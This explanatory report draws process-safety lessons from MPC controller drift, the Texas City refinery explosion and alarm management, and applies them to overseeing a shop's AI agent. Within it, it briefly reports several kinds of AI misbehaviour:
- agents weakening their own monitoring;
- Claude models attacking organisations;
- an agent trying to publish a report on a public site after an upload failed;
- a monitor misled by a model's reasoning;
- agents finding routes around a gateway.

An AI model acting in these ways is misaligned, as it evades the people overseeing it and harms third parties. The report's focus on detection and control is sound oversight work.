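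Safety cases in aviation or nuclear power usually concern a system that stays the same after approval and whose parts engineers understand. Lee and colleagues argue that AI systems fit this pattern badly because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, there is often no agreed correct answer to test against, and a supplier may change the model without telling its users. They propose updating the safety case as new results come in.

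A safety case for the shop's agent therefore has to state the conditions under which the tests were done, and how the owner would find out that they no longer hold:

| Condition in the safety case | How the owner could detect a departure |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach only four tools | A gateway blocks and records every other connection |
| The model is the one that was tested | The software checks the version name and repeats a fixed set of test messages |
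| Customers write in English about recent orders | The software checks the language and the order date |
| No more than 200 claims arrive in a day | A counter raises an alarm |
| Most customers are honest | Staff investigate a random sample of claims |

The first four checks take seconds or hours, and the agent can hand over to its fallback as soon as one fails. Le Houx likewise proposes that automated experiments return control to a person immediately if the incoming data fall outside the range in which the model is confident. Le Houx would also require a safety case before an agent may manage a whole series of experiments, and considers full autonomy too risky for facilities that many research groups share.

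A detector's reliability depends on the evidence it uses. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A network log that shows a connection to an outside address is more dependable, because the agent's reasoning doesn't affect what the log records.

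The last condition in the table is the hardest to check. If 1% of claims are normally false and staff investigate five a day, they will find about one false claim every three weeks. If the share of false claims doubled, staff could need months to distinguish the change from chance, and the agent would be working outside the conditions of its safety case during that time.

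## Keeping the limits in force during operation

A safety case describes the system as engineers tested it. In service, equipment wears and the people who work with the system find some of the limits inconvenient, so the limits can stop working without anyone deciding to remove them.

### Controllers that lose their room to act

Forbes and colleagues attribute the decline of predictive controllers to changes in feedstock, worn equipment and instruments, and new ways of running the plant. By then, the engineers who set a controller up have often moved to other work. *Best practices improve control system performance*, an older trade article in Oil & Gas Journal, reports that such controllers commonly deliver only half their original value within three years. It also reports that controllers were in service 86% of the time on average in one survey and 77% in ethylene plants, the latter equivalent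 to being off for 84 days a year. According to Control Global, about 65% of projects whose models are not regularly maintained are switched off in their second or third year.

Good recent figures are scarce. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers* counted over 20,000 journal articles on MPC, but found that few deal with the daily problems of running it. The Japanese survey in which a third of MPC users complained of deteriorating performance dates from 2010. According to *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), the same survey found that the most pressing problem with software that estimates product quality from other measurements was maintaining the models, rather than their accuracy.

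Forbes and colleagues describe two opposite ways operators may react to a controller they don't understand. Some switch it off whenever it makes a puzzling move, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others give it all responsibility and blame it for every problem in the plant. A puzzling move may be correct, though. For example, when one valve is fully open, an MPC may let one temperature drift off target to bring another closer, which looks like a mistake to somebody used to simple loops. At Saudi Aramco, operators made clearly better use of MPC at sites that gave them basic training in it.

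In *Switching off*, control consultant Boder describes a slower decline. A refinery asked Boder to look at an optimiser that had been off for a long time. The operators had gradually narrowed the ranges of flows, temperatures and pressures until it had almost nothing left to adjust. Boder has seen this problem more often than any other in such controllers.

Narrowing the range allowed for an input can stop the controller from keeping a more important limit. To keep the heated reactor at 100 °C after a disturbance of 3 °C, the controller has to reduce the heating to a quarter of a unit below its usual setting. If an operator has made the usual setting the minimum, the temperature settles at 101 °C. Time in service doesn't show this problem, because the controller is still switched on, so engineers also need to count how many inputs are stuck at a limit.

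A few sites let operators change only the essential limits. This prevents the narrowing, but Boder notes that it also stops good operators from finding better settings. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) proposes software that detects a loss of performance, retunes the controller, and fits a new model only if retuning fails.

### Texas City: a limit that operators routinely exceeded

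On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The official account is the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. Under the procedure, they were to fill the bottom until the level instrument read 50%, or about 6.5 feet. The instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so above about 9 feet it could not show how much liquid the tower held. Two separate alarms were supposed to sound, at 7.6 and 7.9 feet.

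The night crew filled the tower until the instrument read 99%, at which point the true level was 13 feet. The first alarm sounded, but nobody noticed that the second did not. In the morning, after a mix-up about which storage tanks were full, the day crew resumed pumping with the outlet valve closed, so for over three hours almost no liquid left the tower while more flowed in.

| Time | Level on the display (feet) | Actual level (feet) |
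|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 | 67 |
| 11:50 | 8.4 | 98 |
| 12:42 | 8.0 | 140 |
| 13:04 | 7.9 | 158 |

The displayed level fell as the tower filled. Once liquid covered the instrument, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which dropped as a furnace heated it. The operator thought the reading was accurate, because the level normally fell as the tower warmed up.

At 13:14, liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight helped force open the relief valves. The valves discharged into a drum whose stack was open to the air, and flammable liquid shot out of the stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

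Comparing the flow meter readings could have revealed the problem. At 10:10 the meters showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outgoing figure was wrong, but even those readings meant the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The operator's screen for outgoing product did not show the incoming flow, and the procedure did not mention comparing the two.

Operators routinely overfilled the tower, exceeding the instrument's range in 15 of the 19 startups since April 2000, including the last one. The level swung widely during startups, and running the tower empty could damage the furnace. The operators understood that danger but not the danger of a high level, so they exceeded the high limit to stay well above the low one. Over the 19 startups, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five.

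The control computer had recorded all of this, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB they were unaware of it. Managers certified the startup procedure as accurate every year, although it did not cover the swings. Before the last startup, staff had reported that the level instrument was faulty, and the sight glass for checking the level by eye had been unreadable for years. A supervisor stopped the alarm checks for lack of time, then initialled the form to confirm they were complete.

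Following the procedure would probably have prevented the explosion, as BP said afterwards, but that doesn't explain why several crews had broken the procedure for five years. The CSB blames managers who tolerated the deviations, cut budgets and took a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. That rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls. Eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack were better evidence of the risk of an explosion, but neither BP nor the previous owner, Amoco, investigated them.

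### Reviewing changes and bypasses

Plants try to prevent this kind of drift through management of change, a formal review before anyone alters equipment, software, limits or procedures. BP's own policy required a review before staff revised a startup procedure or deliberately ran equipment outside its safe limits. Anyone reviewing the overfilling would have had to ask what happens above 9 feet, and might have recommended a longer instrument or a way to reduce the swings.

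CSB also wanted reviews of changes to staffing and budgets, such as BP's cut to the refinery's central training department from 28 people to eight. By March 2025, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the organisations responsible had dealt with 25 of its 26 recommendations. In the remaining one, CSB asks the federal safety regulator, OSHA, to require reviews of organisational changes.

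The shop could apply the same rule to its agent:

| Change | How it could undermine a limit | Review before use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model may fall for a trick that the old one resisted | Repeat all the tests, then have staff approve its replies for a week |
| New prompt | A line meant to speed up refunds may weaken identity checks | Repeat the tests on refunds and identity |
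| New tool | Store credit gives the agent a way round the refund cap | Redo the hazard list and extend the cap |
| Wider permission | A $200 refund limit doubles the possible loss per hour | Recalculate the margin |
| Fewer staff | Each reviewer has more requests to read | Cut the requests or the agent's authority |

In *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, Shah (2026) likewise advises plants to treat the introduction of AI as a change, assess its hazards and consult the workers it affects.

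Retesting takes many test messages, and somebody has to grade the replies. Suppose the old model gives a bad reply 1% of the time and the new version does so 2% of the time. The owner needs about 2,300 test messages for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. An owner who finds this too much work can keep the old version for as long as the supplier offers it, or give the new one less authority.

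Bypasses need a time limit. The reactor's trip fails 1 time in 100. If staff bypass it for one week a year and take no other precaution, its average chance of failure nearly triples, to about 2.9 in 100. A bypass should therefore have someone responsible for it, a written reason and an expiry time, so that it can't last for months as the broken switch at Buncefield did. In the shop, software can enforce the expiry. If the owner raises the refund limit for the kettle recall, the old limit can return automatically on Friday night. The daily test payment then confirms that the limit is working again.

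Near misses also need a record. At Texas City, some staff feared retaliation for reporting problems. An agent's gateway can log every refused call without relying on staff to report it, though someone still has to read the log. Anthropic has published three examples from its own offices. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but an automatic check blocked it. It would be useful to find out why the upload failed, because the next agent will have the same problem.

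### How many alarms one person can handle

At Texas City, the first high-level alarm came on at 03:09 and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. Two documents that set out how to manage alarms are ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gathers their targets for a single operator's console:

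| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time with more alarms than the operator can handle | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that stay on for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |

The current targets may differ, because these figures predate the latest EEMUA edition and ANSI, the US standards body, now lists the 2016 ISA text as historical. The reasoning behind the average still makes sense. An operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. *Chemical Engineering* puts the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 alarms an hour, which matches the table's boundary for poor performance.

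A few faulty alarms often cause much of the alarm load on operators, so engineers usually fix those first. An operator can also shelve a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time. The time limit matters because a permanently silenced alarm is a bypass that people may forget.

### Two hundred approvals a day

Suppose the shop's agent asks a person to approve 200 actions a day. At 30 seconds each, the approvals take only 100 minutes of an eight-hour day, but they arrive at about four every ten minutes, twice the rate that counts as poor for alarms. The comparison is rough because an approval usually takes less work than an alarm, but the reviewer also has little reason to expect anything wrong.

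Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

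If the shop's reviewer caught 17% of dangerous actions among the first 50 requests and 5% among the other 150, the overall rate would be 8%. The owner would be paying for 100 minutes of review a day to stop about one dangerous action in 12. The real rate could be higher, because the testers were not protecting their own files, and a shop employee might recognise a suspicious refund more easily. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check by another language model. That check blocked 89% of the same commands.

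People may review larger decisions more carefully. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, so this is only indirect evidence, but it fits the idea of having the owner approve one list of 100 refunds instead of 100 separate payments.

Users also remove the permission requests. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran the agent from a command line had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of the rules allowed practically anything. Automatic mode suspends the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These users widen the agent's limits to avoid being interrupted by its questions, whereas plant operators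 tend to narrow an optimiser's limits because its moves surprise them.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval, which was the much weaker check in the study. A run of blocked actions might make the user more alert than the testers were, but the study didn't measure this.

### Signs that an agent is drifting

The shop can see from its logs when an agent is working close to its limits. Suppose 5% of its 120 daily refunds, or about six a day, normally fall between $90 and the $100 limit. Chance alone would produce a day with 15 or more less than once in two years, so 15 is a sensible alarm threshold. The alarm may go off because the agent has found that large offers end complaints quickly, or because customers have discovered the limit. The shop may also have raised its prices, in which case nothing is wrong.

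Refused calls are another useful signal, but only when compared with that agent's normal rate. At Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's automatic mode, about 10% of sessions include a refusal. A rise may mean that the agent is trying different ways to do something it isn't allowed to do. A sudden fall also deserves attention, because somebody may have loosened a rule, or the agent may have found a route that the gateway doesn't check.

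The owner can look for a route around the gateway by comparing two independent records, as the Texas City operators could have compared their flow meters. If the gateway approved $2,000 of refunds in a day and the bank paid out $2,300, $300 bypassed the gateway.

Reviewers can also become less careful over time. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, suggests tracking how many cases the agent passes to people and how long they take to resolve them. Panigrahi is an executive at a software supplier and reports no trial of these measures, but they are easy to collect. If the typical approval time drops from 30 seconds to five, the reviewer has probably stopped reading the cases.

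Testing the reviewer directly is better. The owner can include 20 fake dangerous requests a month, with the payment disabled, and count how many the reviewer refuses. A reviewer who performed like Anthropic's testers would catch about three. This serves as a proof test of the reviewer and may also keep them more alert.

None of these counts covers what the agent writes. Staff can measure how close a $95 refund is to a $100 limit, but they can't measure how close a promise to a customer is to a limit, so they have to read a random sample of messages.

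### Inspectors, investigators and suppliers

Plants are also accountable to outside agencies. After the Texas City explosion, CSB conducted 370 interviews, reviewed over 30,000 documents and tested the failed instruments. Inspection before the accident was much weaker. OSHA had visited the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the risk of a disaster. After the explosion, it found 301 violations and fined BP $21 million.

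The explosion also led to a reporting standard. According to CSB, the American Petroleum Institute's RP 754 sorts safety indicators into four tiers, two suitable for nationwide public reporting and two for use within a plant. Under a similar scheme for agents, owners could report leaks and large wrong payments publicly and keep records of refused calls and overdue tests internal.

The 2026 incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and OpenAI's cases of agents that weakened their monitoring became public because the companies disclosed them. Such disclosure is useful, but it lets the developer choose which records to publish. Victims may not know they have anything to report, as was true of two organisations that Claude models attacked.

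The shop's owner also depends on a supplier who can change the agent at short notice. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several plans would use the automatic check instead of asking the user. Users who had fixed their own setting kept it, and large business customers had longer to prepare. By Anthropic's figures, the change made the agent safer, but a week is little time to repeat a set of tests. Anthropic also compared its agent with OpenAI's, and noted that OpenAI had released a new version of its checker the week before, which could change the results of the comparison.

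An owner can ask the supplier for notice of changes and for continued access to the old version. That access also matters after an accident. At Texas City, rescuers had to move some valves whose original positions nobody had recorded, so CSB reconstructed some of them from interviews. The shop can save its prompts, permissions and tool logs, but if the supplier has withdrawn the model, nobody can rerun the agent to find out why it acted as it did.
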